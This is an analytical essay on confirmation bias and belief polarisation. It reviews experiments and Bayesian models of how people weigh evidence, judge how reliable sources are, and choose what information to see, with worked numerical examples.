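People on opposite sides can rate a study very differently even if they respond to its evidence in the same way. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that capital punishment deters murder, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that finds deterrence, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 2. The supporter rises to 89% and the opponent to 33%, an equal shift in log odds. If asked how likely the study is to have reached the right conclusion, they will give those same figures. An equally strong study with the opposite result would return both to their original beliefs, and the supporter would think the first study was probably right while the opponent would think the second was.

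Gerber and Green illustrate this argument with a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, heard from a dozen of his colleagues, and concluded that he is doing badly. Another colleague then tells her that he is very capable. She will probably find this report unconvincing, with good reason, but it should still improve her opinion of him slightly. If she rates the report as unconvincing, her rating therefore does not show how much it changed her opinion.

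This explanation works best for ratings of how convincing a study is. The participants in 1979 and 2014 also thought that the study supporting their view was better conducted, although the same methods appeared on both sides. Whether a reader's prior belief should affect her judgement of a method is a separate question from whether her belief changed.

Gerber and Green also looked for polarisation outside the laboratory, in yearly Gallup figures for approval of the US president from 1953 to 1988. If Democrats and Republicans filtered the news in their own party's favour, approval should have risen in one party while it fell or stayed the same in the other. Instead, the yearly changes in the two parties correlated at 0.77. Gerber and Green then compared each party with Independents, who have less reason to interpret the news in a party's favour. Partisans' approval changed by about as much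 as Independents' did, and supporters responded only slightly less when the news was bad for their party.

The estimated reduction was 0.13 for Democrats and 0.01 for Republicans, where 1 would roughly mean ignoring all bad news. But with only 29 yearly changes, the Democrats' figure is also compatible with a reduction of about 0.45. Gerber and Green add that yearly averages would miss polarisation that fades within weeks, and that people with more extreme ideologies might react differently. The data also end in 1988, so they don't show how partisans have responded to news since then.

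### Assigning the belief instead

Supporters and opponents of capital punishment may also have read different research, trust different institutions or care about different consequences. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the belief themselves, as in the urn experiments. In an experiment by Koehler (1993), which Gerber and Green describe, participants acquired preconceptions about fictitious scientific issues and then rated research on them. They too rated research lower when it contradicted their preconceptions, so the harsher ratings do not depend on long-held convictions or on differences between the people who hold them.

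Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, gave students expectations about a fourth-grade girl's ability by showing them a film that suggested she came from either a well-off background or a poor one. Half of each group then judged her ability. The other half first watched her take a test, on which she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong.

Students who had seen only her background placed her close to her actual school grade, whichever film they had watched. Among those who had also seen the test, students who thought she was well off rated her ability higher than students who thought she was poor. Watching the same performance had apparently made the two groups' ratings diverge. Because students were assigned to a film at random, differences between them cannot explain the gap.

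How to interpret this result depends on whether students who saw no test gave their honest opinion. They may have expected less of a poor child but thought it unfair to mark her down for her background alone. The test would then have given the students who saw it an excuse to state a belief they already had, and the apparent shift in belief would partly be a change in what students were willing to write. To rule this out, researchers would need a measure of expectations that did not feel like judging a child, such as a paid bet on her test score.

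### Leaving the evidence unclear

The girl's uneven performance was open to interpretation, which may have made the bias stronger. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, looked for such an effect using real research on whether human activity causes rising temperatures and whether the death penalty deters murder. They cite Gallup polls in which the share of Democrats who blamed human activity for rising temperatures increased from 68% to 78% between 2003 and 2013, while the share of Republicans fell from 52% to 39%. Members of the two parties may have followed different news over those ten years, so the polls do not show that the same evidence made their views diverge.

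In the experiment, 608 online participants stated their belief on a scale from −8 to 8, read six short summaries of research, rated the direction and strength of each as evidence, and stated their belief again. The researchers had chosen two summaries that supported the claim, two that opposed it, and two that earlier readers had placed in the middle. One of the middle summaries on each topic turned out to read as opposing the claim, leaving one unclear summary per topic.

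Participants' prior beliefs affected how they read the summaries, but much less than the content did. Ratings of a summary differed by 0.8 to 2.1 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale, depending on the topic and kind of summary. By comparison, a person with a neutral prior rated the summaries supporting human-caused warming at 5.4 and those opposing it at −3.9.

The influence of the prior was no greater for the unclear summaries. On climate, it was slightly stronger than for opposing summaries but weaker than for supporting ones, and on the death penalty it was the weakest of the three. Among 127 people who had passed a stricter reading test, the prior had the most influence for the unclear climate summary, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. Fryer and colleagues also warn that a point near the middle of the scale may not mean the same as a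 point near the end. The experiment used only one unclear summary on each topic, so we can learn little from it about ambiguity in general.

Fryer and colleagues were puzzled to find that people's prior beliefs influenced their ratings mainly when a summary agreed with those beliefs. Among people who already believed a claim, firmer believers rated supporting summaries higher, but the strength of their belief made less difference to how they rated opposing ones. This differs from the usual account, in which people accept evidence that supports their beliefs at face value and look for faults in the rest. The researchers note that they may have had too few participants to be sure of the pattern.

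Fryer and colleagues propose that people use their current belief to interpret an unclear signal, then update that belief based on the interpretation. Two people who read the same evidence could therefore end up disagreeing more. On each topic, 32.9% of participants moved further from the average belief. The researchers report that more than half did so on at least one of the two topics, which makes polarisation sound more common than it was. If the two topics were unrelated, about 55% would do so at least once, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

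Even a third may be too high, because people often give a slightly different answer when they see the same question again, and some of those changes will happen to be outwards. Nobody in the experiment answered twice without reading the summaries, so we can't subtract these chance changes. The spread of beliefs increased on climate (p = 0.03) but not detectably on the death penalty (p = 0.45). Random answering errors should be about as common in both sets of answers, so they shouldn't widen the spread. The wider spread on climate is therefore better evidence of polarisation than the count of individuals.

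### Hostile sources and hostile arguments

A partisan may discount evidence because of who reports it. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, tested this four days before the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 268 Americans how likely Donald Trump was to win, then told them that the polling analyst Nate Silver had a gut feeling Trump would win. Half read that this report came from *The New York Times* and half that it came from Fox News. Participants then gave a new probability and earned more if it proved accurate.

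Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for Silver's gut feeling, so the researchers calculated the ratio implied by each person's change in belief. The table converts the average ratios into the new probability for someone who began at 50%.

| Source of the forecast | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| Fox News | 50.4% | 52.7% |

Republicans changed their views most when the forecast came from a newspaper they would not expect to favour Trump. In a second experiment, 260 other people read that the historian Allan Lichtman had predicted a win for Kamala Harris, and Democrats changed their views most when the source was Fox News. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise matters more than whether a source is on the reader's side.

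These data barely support the conclusion, though a report that goes against its source's usual leanings may well deserve more weight. In the first experiment, the difference between the two sources was not significant in either party, and among Republicans it was smaller than its standard error. People who had already thought a Trump win likely changed their minds less. The researchers took this as a sign that surprise affected the responses, but random errors in the first answers would produce the same pattern. The results do show that, on average, neither party moved away from Silver's forecast, whichever source reported it.

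In most tests of polarisation, researchers choose the issues, and many participants may not care deeply about them. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked people which political issue mattered most to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. Participants' attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Guess and Coppock had speculated that polarisation might appear where opponents routinely insult each other. People in such a setting may be reacting to the insult, or learning that the speaker is hostile and untrustworthy, so they could move away from an argument without having weighed its evidence unfairly.

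## When unequal weighting is rational and when it is an error

Someone who distrusts a source because it contradicts her may have a good reason. Most evidence outside the laboratory comes from sources that could be wrong, and an improbable report is a sign of an unreliable source. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who says Elvis Presley is outside. Most people would trust the friend less and hardly change their beliefs about Elvis. Critics of research on confirmation bias argue that participants who rate unwelcome studies lower may be reasoning the same way.

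### Judging a source by its report

Suppose a woman is 80% sure of a claim and hears about it from sources she knows nothing about. Each source is equally likely to be fully reliable or to guess at random. A source that guesses is right half the time.

A contrary report can come about in three ways: the claim is false and the source is reliable (10%), the claim is false and the source guesses correctly (5%), or the claim is true and the source guesses wrongly (20%). These probabilities add up to 35%, so after a contrary report, the probability that the source is reliable is 10/35 and the probability that the claim is true is 20/35. The table also gives the results for a supporting report.

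| What she has heard | Source is reliable | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% |
| A contrary report | 29% | 57% |
| A supporting report | 62% | 92% |
| One of each, from two sources | 13% (contrary), 53% (supporting) | 80% |

She ends up trusting the supporting source four times as much as the contrary one, yet her belief is back where it started. A source of this kind supports a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 25% of the time, so the two reports have likelihood ratios of 3 in opposite directions, which cancel. She inferred the contrary source's low rating from her belief and its report together, so the rating does not make that report weaker evidence about the claim. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Koehler set out a Bayesian model of this kind in 1993 to show that people can reasonably rate evidence by whether it fits their beliefs.

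### Using the same report twice

She makes an error if she then reweighs the report using the source's new rating. For a source with a probability r of being reliable, the likelihood ratio of a report is (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 when r is 50%. If she lowers the contrary source to 29% and then uses that figure to weigh the report that lowered it, the ratio falls to 1.8. If she does the same with the supporting source, the ratio rises to 4.2.

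| Report | Correct belief | Belief after using the report twice |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 57% | 69% |
| Supporting | 92% | 94% |
| One of each | 80% | 90% |

The last row assumes that she rates both sources from her original belief of 80%. If she instead updates her belief after each report, she ends at 89% when the disconfirming one comes first and 93% when it comes second. An opponent who starts at 20% and makes the same mistake ends at about 10%, so their beliefs move further apart after the same two reports. In equation (8.1), both people give a confirming report a weight of 1.31 and a disconfirming one a weight of 0.54.

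Lord, Ross and Lepper drew this distinction in 1979. In a passage that Pilgrim and colleagues quote, they accepted that people should interpret new evidence in light of what they know, but objected that the students in their study had used the interpreted evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias". Fryer and colleagues call the same mistake "double updating" and base their model of polarisation on it.

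The revised ratings are also valid for weighing reports on other subjects. Suppose the same two sources disagree about an unrelated question on which the woman has no opinion. She should give a ratio of 4.2 to the report from the source that agreed with her earlier and 1.8 to the other report, which takes her from 50% to 70%. Someone who had been 80% sure that the first claim was false should go from 50% to 30%. Both people started at 50% and heard the same reports, and neither has made a mistake. So an observer who sees people favour sources that have agreed with them before can't tell whether they are in error without knowing how they came to trust those sources.

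### Evidence that people do this

Readers of mixed evidence on climate change and the death penalty rated summaries according to their prior beliefs, as the woman in the example correctly does. To find an error, a researcher has to look at how people then use those ratings.

Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, tried to do this with a puzzle about two invented nations testing missiles. One nation had succeeded in one of six attempts and the other in four of six. Another missile then exploded successfully on their border, and nobody knew who had launched it. The 255 online participants said whether they wanted to change their estimate of each nation's skill, and by how much.

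In the group that answered no question about who had launched the missile, 34.7% raised their estimate only for the nation with the better record. Another 12.5% raised both estimates but raised that nation's more, 13.9% raised both equally, and 20.8% changed neither. (These percentages fit a group of 72, but the paper reports 66, probably because it swapped the sizes of two groups.) Dewitt and colleagues count the 12.5% as double updating and the 13.9% as correct.

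That classification is doubtful. Equal increases would be correct if the records were two in six and four in six. The researchers worked out that case in detail, but after a pilot they changed the weaker record to one in six. Under their own model's assumptions, the stronger nation's estimated success rate should then rise by about 3.0 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 2.4, because a record of one in six leaves less doubt about the underlying rate. People who raised the stronger nation's estimate slightly more than the weaker one's may have been right.

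The 34.7% made a clearer mistake by treating "probably the stronger nation" as "the stronger nation" and crediting it with the whole explosion. Asking people first how likely each nation was to have launched the missile did not significantly reduce this error. Yet nearly everyone who was asked gave an uncertain answer, and one group's average of 77.7% for the stronger nation was close to the correct 80%. Many people can evidently state an uncertainty accurately and then ignore it. This error would exaggerate whatever record each side already had, much as double updating would, but the participants had no opinion to defend and saw only one ambiguous event.

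Thaler asked half of his participants to guess the answer again after seeing a political message. They moved towards the message more often when it suited their party, and differences in how far they trusted the messages accounted for the gap. Beliefs followed trust, as they should in his design, because only True News sent true messages.

Double updating also predicts that people's beliefs will move further apart when measured before and after they read mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock found no such movement when they compared people who had read mixed reports with people who had read inconclusive ones, although they could have missed a modest effect. There is therefore little evidence that people make this error on questions they care about.

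### Forgetting why a source seemed reliable

Pilgrim and colleagues propose a different error, which arises between reports. After a contrary report, the woman's beliefs about the claim and the source are linked, because the source is more likely to be reliable if the claim is false. She has to remember this link to interpret the source's next report correctly. In their model, she remembers only two separate probabilities, a high one that the claim is true and a low one that the source is reliable, and treats them as unrelated.

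They argue that people have to simplify in some way like this because the number of combinations to track grows so fast with the number of beliefs. Someone with 300 yes-or-no beliefs would need to track about 10^90 combinations to keep every link between them, but only 600 numbers if she dropped all the links.

The next table applies their model to a woman who starts out 80% confident in a claim and hears from two sources, one always against it and the other always for it. As in their simulations, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50%, and she at first thinks each source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

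| Reports, in order | Correct belief | Belief if she forgets the links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against, then 1 for | 80% | 80% |
| 2 against, then 2 for | 80% | 82% |
| 5 against, then 5 for | 80% | 87% |
| 5 for, then 5 against | 80% | 97% |

The first row shows how this account differs from double updating. With only one report from each source, there is no link to forget and so no bias, but someone who used each report twice would already have changed their belief. The error grows with repeated reports. An opponent who started at 20% and heard the reports in the third row would end at about 3%, because she heard the reports that agreed with her view first.

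Pilgrim and colleagues reinterpreted two older experiments rather than running a new one. In one, a simulated election by Redlawsk (2002), people who judged information as it arrived came to like their preferred candidate more after reading something negative about him. People who expected to take a memory test and justify their choice came to like him less. Remembering the evidence would keep people from forgetting the links, which could explain the difference. But expecting to justify a choice could also make people more careful, which is how Redlawsk explained the result. To reproduce it, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to change their model so that unreliable sources were wrong more often than right.

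In the other experiment, by Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), people chose between two restaurants. They significantly preferred the one whose best feature came first when they saw the features one at a time, but not when each restaurant's features appeared together on a page. This result is equally consistent with the model and with the older idea that an early favourite biases how people interpret later information.

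The memory argument is also weaker in the laboratory than in everyday life, because one claim and one source give only four combinations to track. Doubts about reliability can't easily explain why people give biased weight to balls drawn from an urn when everyone knows its contents.

### When people can rationally move apart

Two people who agree on how probable the evidence would be under each possibility cannot move in opposite directions if both follow Bayes' rule. With only two possibilities, this is because both people multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that it also holds for a whole scale of possibilities, such as how many murders an execution prevents. If one person's beliefs shift upwards along the scale, the evidence must be at least as probable at the top as at the bottom, and if the other's shift downwards, the reverse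 must hold. Both conditions can hold only if the evidence moves neither person.

Models of rational polarisation avoid this result by adding a second question on which people differ. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment is 80% sure that it deters murder, but suspects that criminologists are biased against it. She thinks each study has a 50% chance of being so biased that it reports "no deterrence" whatever the truth, and is otherwise 80% accurate. She therefore expects a study to find deterrence 40% of the time if deterrence is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Two studies with opposite results then have a likelihood ratio of (0.4 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.7, in favour of deterrence, which raises her confidence to 91%. An opponent who starts at 20% and suspects the opposite bias drops to 9%.

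Pilgrim and colleagues attribute an explanation of this kind to Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), who identified which belief structures allow rational people to polarise and applied two of them to the 1979 experiment. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) explained polarisation over climate change by differences in worldview and trust in scientists. Henderson and Gebharter (2021) studied the simpler case in which a report depends only on the claim and the source's reliability, and concluded that people polarise only if they start with different views of both.

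*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* contains a similar theorem. In its model, a person thinks a signal may come either from the source as described or from some other process she suspects. Mixed evidence can strengthen opposite beliefs only if what people suspect depends on what they already believe, because if everyone has the same suspicion, the evidence moves everyone the same way or not at all.

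*The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) cites Benoît and Dubra (2019) for the stronger claim that people who care only about accuracy can polarise, and that the experiments give no reason to think the necessary conditions were absent. This puts the burden of proof on those who see polarisation as a mistake. But a model in which such people can polarise does not show that the 1979 participants reasoned that way. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants about their suspicions of bias before showing them the studies, and check whether those suspicions were strong enough to produce the change in their views.

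Rational people can also move apart because they check different things. In *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), people can pay to examine evidence more closely, and they are generally willing to pay more after it contradicts them. In the earlier example, a woman at 80% hears one report of each kind. If both sources are in fact guessing and she investigates only the contrary one, she discovers that it is worthless and goes to 92%. An opponent who investigates only the other source goes to 8%. Both have used what they learned correctly. This resembles the 1979 experiment, where most of the reported movement apart came after students had read criticisms of the studies. Investigating only the contrary source need not protect a belief on average, because the woman would have abandoned hers if that source had proved reliable.

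Other models replace reliability with a rule of thumb. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), people treat evidence as less certain the further its provider's beliefs are from their own. Polarisation lasts only if trust falls quickly enough with this distance that people with very different beliefs stop influencing each other. If some influence always remains, they eventually agree, though this can take so long that the disagreement is effectively stable.

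### What limited trust explains

The limited-trust model also produces what its authors call confirmatory updating, and this does not require different suspicions. The person behaves as if the probability of a signal were

τ × (probability according to the source's description) + (1 − τ) × (probability under the process she suspects)

where τ is her trust in the description. The worked example is close to a case of this, with τ at one half and random guessing as the suspected process.

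Suppose the sources are in fact always right, as described, and the claim is true as often as the woman expects, in 80% of cases. She then hears support 80% of the time, which raises her belief to 92%, and a contrary report 20% of the time, which lowers it to 57%. On average, her belief rises from 80% to 85%, so she drifts towards what she already thought. By the same calculation, someone who starts at 20% drifts to 15% on average. Someone who fully trusted the sources would not drift on average.

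This result is weaker than its name suggests. One person's average assumes that the claim is true in 80% of cases, and the other's assumes 20%. In any single case both people hear the same report, and a supporting report raises their confidence from 80% to 92% and from 20% to 43%. They also give supporting and contrary reports equal weight. An observer who accepted the sources' stated accuracy would see both people respond too little to every report, which is conservatism. If the suspected process were more accurate than the described one, the drift would be towards the middle instead.

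The model makes the testable prediction that people who don't fully trust the description of their evidence will respond less to signals that are rarer under both possibilities, even when the likelihood ratio is the same. A signal that has a 60% chance if a claim is true and 30% if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2, and so does one with chances of 6% and 3%. Someone who trusts these figures completely should treat the two signals as equally strong. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the signal comes from a process that produces it half the time whether or not the claim is true, the first ratio falls to 1.84 and the second to 1.35, because seeing the rarer signal gives her more reason to doubt the description. The paper cites an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people did, on average, respond less to the rarer signals. It also cites Hu (2026), who found that 95% of participants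 behaved as if they were not completely confident in the description of their evidence. Incomplete trust may therefore be common even in experiments designed to leave no room for it, and could account for some of the conservatism found in them.

### The claim that confirmation bias is adaptive

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious argument, mostly about how to choose evidence. They imagine someone who must decide between two hypotheses and can consult any of a range of sources, and they ask which source gives her the lowest chance of a wrong decision. They use mathematics from quantum theory, which allows for observations that have no joint probability, so the order in which she makes them matters. They find that the more probable a hypothesis already is, the closer the best source lies to it.

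Choosing such a source does little to protect a belief. In one of their settings, a person is 70% sure of a hypothesis. The best source says "yes" 96% of the time if she is right and 68% of the time if she is wrong. A "yes" raises her confidence to 77%, but a "no" lowers it to 23%, so she then thinks the hypothesis is probably false. The source she chose will probably agree with her, but she takes its disagreement very seriously, whereas people with confirmation bias are thought to discount disagreement.

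Choosing sources in this way reduces error faster than relying on a single fixed source, but the advantage is much smaller than Brody and colleagues' comparison suggests. They say that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of observations when the person chooses sources this way, but slowly with a fixed source. If the fixed source's reports are independent, its error also falls exponentially, at about half the rate with the figures they use. After 100 reports, a person who began at 50% would be wrong about 13% of the time with the fixed source and 8% with the best choices. The size of this advantage depends on the range of sources they assume. They also assume that every source is honest, and warn that the strategy could do harm where sources set out to mislead.

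In a supplement, Brody and colleagues argue that the 1979 result on weighing evidence is consistent with Bayes' rule. In their example, a question has five possible answers, and one person is 96% sure of the second while another is 96% sure of the fourth. As evidence gradually shows that the third is correct, the distance between their beliefs can grow for a time. Brody and colleagues measure this distance as the angle between the two people's lists of probabilities. When the evidence follows its expected course exactly, the angle grows only from 76.9° to about 77.4° before it shrinks.

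In Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 study, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Two people who follow Bayes' rule and agree on the likelihoods cannot move in opposite directions on a question with two answers, but the gap between them can grow as they move the same way. If they are 98% and 80% sure of a claim and see evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 4, they drop to 92% and 50%. The gap more than doubles, although both have moved by the same amount in log odds.

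### Changing the conclusion changes more than the motive

Researchers often try to show that political loyalties bias people's reasoning by giving them matched information. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two standard designs. In "outcome switching", everyone reads about the same method, but the researchers vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's party. In "party cues", everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. Both designs assign people at random, so any difference in their answers must come from the change in conclusion or endorsement. But besides affecting how much people would like the information to be true, that change affects how well it fits what they already believe, or how far they trust whoever endorses it.

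In the worked example, the effect is large even though the woman has no preference about whether the claim is true. She gives a source a 62% chance of being reliable if it supports the claim and 29% if it contradicts it. Researchers running an outcome-switching experiment would find this gap of 33 percentage points and might attribute it to motivated reasoning.

Williams applies the criticism to a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues (2019) of 51 such experiments with over 18,000 participants. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether the same protesters had obstructed pedestrians, depending on what they were told the protest was about. They may have had different expectations about how such protesters behave. In another, people who could interpret a table of figures about a skin cream did worse when the same figures challenged their views on gun control. This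 mistake need not involve a motive either, because people also misjudge arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve when the subject is neutral, such as whether roses are living things.

Measuring people's political outlook does not show whether group ties or beliefs led them to weigh evidence unequally. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* treats outlook as a decent proxy for the group ties that are supposed to motivate people, but outlook is just as good a proxy for what they believe.

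The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that people hold their prior beliefs for motivated reasons in the first place. Williams answers that this may be true but that the experiments cannot show it, because they provide no evidence about where the beliefs came from. He bases his own case for motivated reasoning on a broader theory, in which partisans unconsciously act as press secretaries for their side. He argues that researchers should judge such theories by how simply they explain many findings, since an inventive enough person can explain almost any single experiment without motives. This is a fair point about how to choose between theories, but in making it he concedes that the matched-information experiments do not settle the question.

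The criticism has a different consequence for confirmation bias, which does not require a motive. If prior beliefs caused the unequal ratings, that is what we would expect from confirmation bias. But the experiments show only that beliefs influence how people rate evidence. They have no benchmark for how large that influence should be, so they do not show that it is too large.

Williams lists three ways to separate motives from beliefs: use topics on which people have no prior beliefs, measure those beliefs and rule out their influence, or change the motive directly. He regards Thaler's experiment as compelling evidence of the second kind, although prior opinions could still explain its results. An experiment can use the third method by paying people if a randomly chosen urn is in use.

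Researchers could test whether people are too hard on contrary sources by giving them the worked example, stating the chance that each source is reliable, and asking after every report how likely the claim is to be true and the source to be reliable. If the prior for the claim is 50%, a single report gives no information about the source's reliability, so correct reasoning and double updating give the same answer, and any shortfall in updating measures conservatism. If the prior is 80%, correct reasoning lowers it to 57% after a contrary report, while double updating lowers it only to 69%. A second report from the same source would then test whether people forget the link between their belief in the claim and their trust in the source.

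## How people choose which evidence to see

Doctors choose which tests to order, and voters choose which newspapers to read. Unlike participants in the experiments with urns and drifting dots, they can make the mistake of choosing less informative evidence than was available. To show that they made this mistake, a researcher needs to know what they would have learned from the alternatives.

### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

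Laboratory research on the subject began with a number puzzle in Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but people tended to think of something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". If they then tried 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, the answer was "yes", because those sets also fitted the true rule.

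Six people announced the correct rule on their first try. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion. Wason concluded that those who announced several wrong rules were unable or unwilling to test their hypotheses.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that trying cases you expect to fit your guess, which they called positive testing, is often a good way to find out that you are wrong. Whether it works depends on how your guess relates to the truth. The table compares Wason's situation with its reverse.

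| True rule | Guess | Trying a set that fits the guess | Trying a set that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Each number is two more than the last | 8, 10, 12: "yes", and the error stays hidden | 1, 5, 12: "yes", which reveals the error |
| Each number is two more than the last | Any increasing numbers | 1, 5, 12: "no", which reveals the error | 6, 4, 2: "no", and the error stays hidden |

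Positive testing, which means trying cases that fit one's guess, can reveal that the guess is too broad but not that it is too narrow. Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than many more obvious rules, so that people who relied on confirming cases would almost certainly go wrong.

Positive testing has a large advantage when a hypothesis is about something rare, as many real hypotheses are. Suppose that 10 of a factory's 1,000 workers handle a certain solvent, 10 have a rash, and 5 are in both groups. A doctor suspects that the solvent always causes the rash and that nothing else does. If she examines a worker who handles the solvent, which is a positive test, there is a 50% chance that he has no rash, which would prove her wrong. If she examines one who doesn't handle it, the chance of finding a rash is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%. The positive test is about a hundred times as likely to prove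 her wrong.

People also don't always rely on positive tests. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates who only had to assess hypotheses consistently tried to disprove them. They used a different strategy when they had to come up with the hypotheses themselves, as in Wason's puzzle. People may therefore do poorly on the puzzle partly because it is hard to think of an alternative rule.

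A positive test can always produce an unwelcome answer. Someone who suspects that a stranger is an extravert may ask whether he enjoys parties, and he can say no. Readers are much less likely to find unwelcome evidence in an article whose title shows that it supports their view.

### Two to one for agreeable articles

In most experiments on selective exposure, participants state an opinion or make a decision and then choose what to read from a list of titles, typically with half on each side. Other experimenters have let participants choose headlines, as Faia and colleagues did, or recorded how long participants looked at each option, as in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*.

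The early results conflicted. In a 1961 study by Adams, mothers overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that agreed with their view on whether genes or upbringing mattered more to a child's development. But Freedman and Sears reviewed the research in 1965 and found that laboratory experiments contradicted the expected preference for agreeing views about as often as they supported it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. They excluded studies of positive testing, because the answer to a question can either support or contradict the belief being tested.

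The average preference for agreeable information was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), where d is measured in standard deviations. The estimate was 0.38 (0.32 to 0.44) when the analysis allowed for real differences between studies. Hart and colleagues convert the 0.36 into odds of 1.92 to 1. At those odds, if everyone had to choose between an agreeable article and a disagreeable one, about 66% would choose the agreeable one.

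The groups differed far more than chance would explain. The next table shows the average effects under different conditions, converted in the same way. A figure of 1 means no preference, and a figure below 1 means people preferred information that contradicted their views.

| Condition | Odds of choosing agreeable information |
|---|---|
| Issue linked to lasting values: yes / no | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| Participants closed-minded: more / less | 3.5 / 1.2 |
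| Confidence in own view: low / high | 2.3 / 1.5 |
| Quality of the information on offer: high / low | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| More useful for the task: agreeable / disagreeable information | 2.7 / 0.5 |

The last row matters most for deciding whether the preference is a mistake. People about to debate an issue, for example, need to know the other side's arguments. When disagreeable information was more useful for their task, participants preferred it by about two to one. That figure comes from only 11 groups, and the figures for closed-mindedness come from 6 each. Having an important personal outcome at stake did not reduce the preference for agreeable information.

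When choosing which evidence to see, people who were surer of their views were more willing to look at evidence against them. Hart and colleagues suggest that unconfident people avoid challenges because they doubt they could refute them. In the experiments with drifting dots, by contrast, people who became surer of their first answer seemed to discount contrary evidence more.

If journals preferred to publish studies that found selective exposure, the average effect would be too high. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each group's result against its size. Selective publication would leave a gap where small groups with small effects should be, and they saw none. In a second plot, the effects appeared to follow a bell curve. But both plots are judged by eye, and large real differences between studies make them harder to read. Also, 279 of the 300 groups came from journal articles.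 The seven groups from dissertations and theses showed a much stronger preference (d = 1.00), and the eight from other unpublished documents showed a slightly weaker one (d = 0.28).

Nobody appears to have re-analysed these data with newer methods that estimate how much selective publication inflates an average. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (2024), a survey of over 68,000 meta-analyses, found notable bias in every field it covered, and more in psychology than in medicine. The true preference could therefore be somewhat weaker than two to one, though selective publication is unlikely to have created all of it.

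### When the agreeable source is the better one

Counting how often people choose evidence that agrees with their beliefs cannot show whether they chose badly. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that A is true and a 30% chance that B is. She will win a prize for guessing correctly and can consult one of two sources. The first leans towards A. It always says "A" when A is true, but says "B" only half the time when B is true. The second leans towards B. It always says "B" when B is true, but says "A" only half the time when A is true.

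| What happens | A-leaning source | B-leaning source |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and the source says "A" | 70% | 35% |
| A is true and the source says "B" | never | 35% |
| B is true and the source says "A" | 15% | never |
| B is true and the source says "B" | 15% | 30% |
| Correct guesses, making the best use of the report | 85% | 70% |

If she consults the A-leaning source, she should guess whatever it says. She will be wrong only when B is true and the source says "A", which happens 15% of the time. If she consults the B-leaning source and it says "B", A is still slightly more likely (35% against 30%), so she should guess A whatever it says. She will then be right 70% of the time, the same as if she had consulted neither source.

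Information helps her only if it can change her guess from A to B, so she needs a source whose "B" she would believe. The A-leaning source qualifies because it says "B" only when B is true. Similarly, a newspaper's criticism of the party it supports is more convincing than criticism from a rival paper. The A-leaning source will probably agree with her, which would raise her belief in A only from 70% to 82%, but a "B" would cut that belief to zero.

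The advantage depends on how the sources are biased. These two sometimes make false reports, but a biased source may instead tell the truth and omit facts that don't suit its side. Suppose one source reveals A 70% of the time when A is true, reveals B only 30% of the time when B is true, and otherwise says nothing. The opposing source reveals B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time. The woman now does better with the opposing source. If it says nothing, she guesses A, and she is wrong only when B is true and the source has failed to report it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. If she consults the source on her own side, silence leaves A and B equally likely, and she will be wrong 21% of the time.

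### Advisers who lie and advisers who stay silent

Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, built an experiment on this contrast. The 344 participants guessed whether a ball drawn from a basket of 20 was green or orange, and could earn $10 for a correct guess. They knew how many balls of each colour were in the basket, so the prior probability of each colour was between 20% and 80%. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers, knowing exactly how often each adviser would give each message.

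In six of the choices, the advisers sometimes made false reports, and in six others they sometimes withheld the truth. When 70% of the balls were green, the best possible results were as follows.

| Adviser | If advisers make false reports | If advisers withhold the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards green | 91% correct | 79% correct |
| Leans towards orange | 79% correct | 91% correct |

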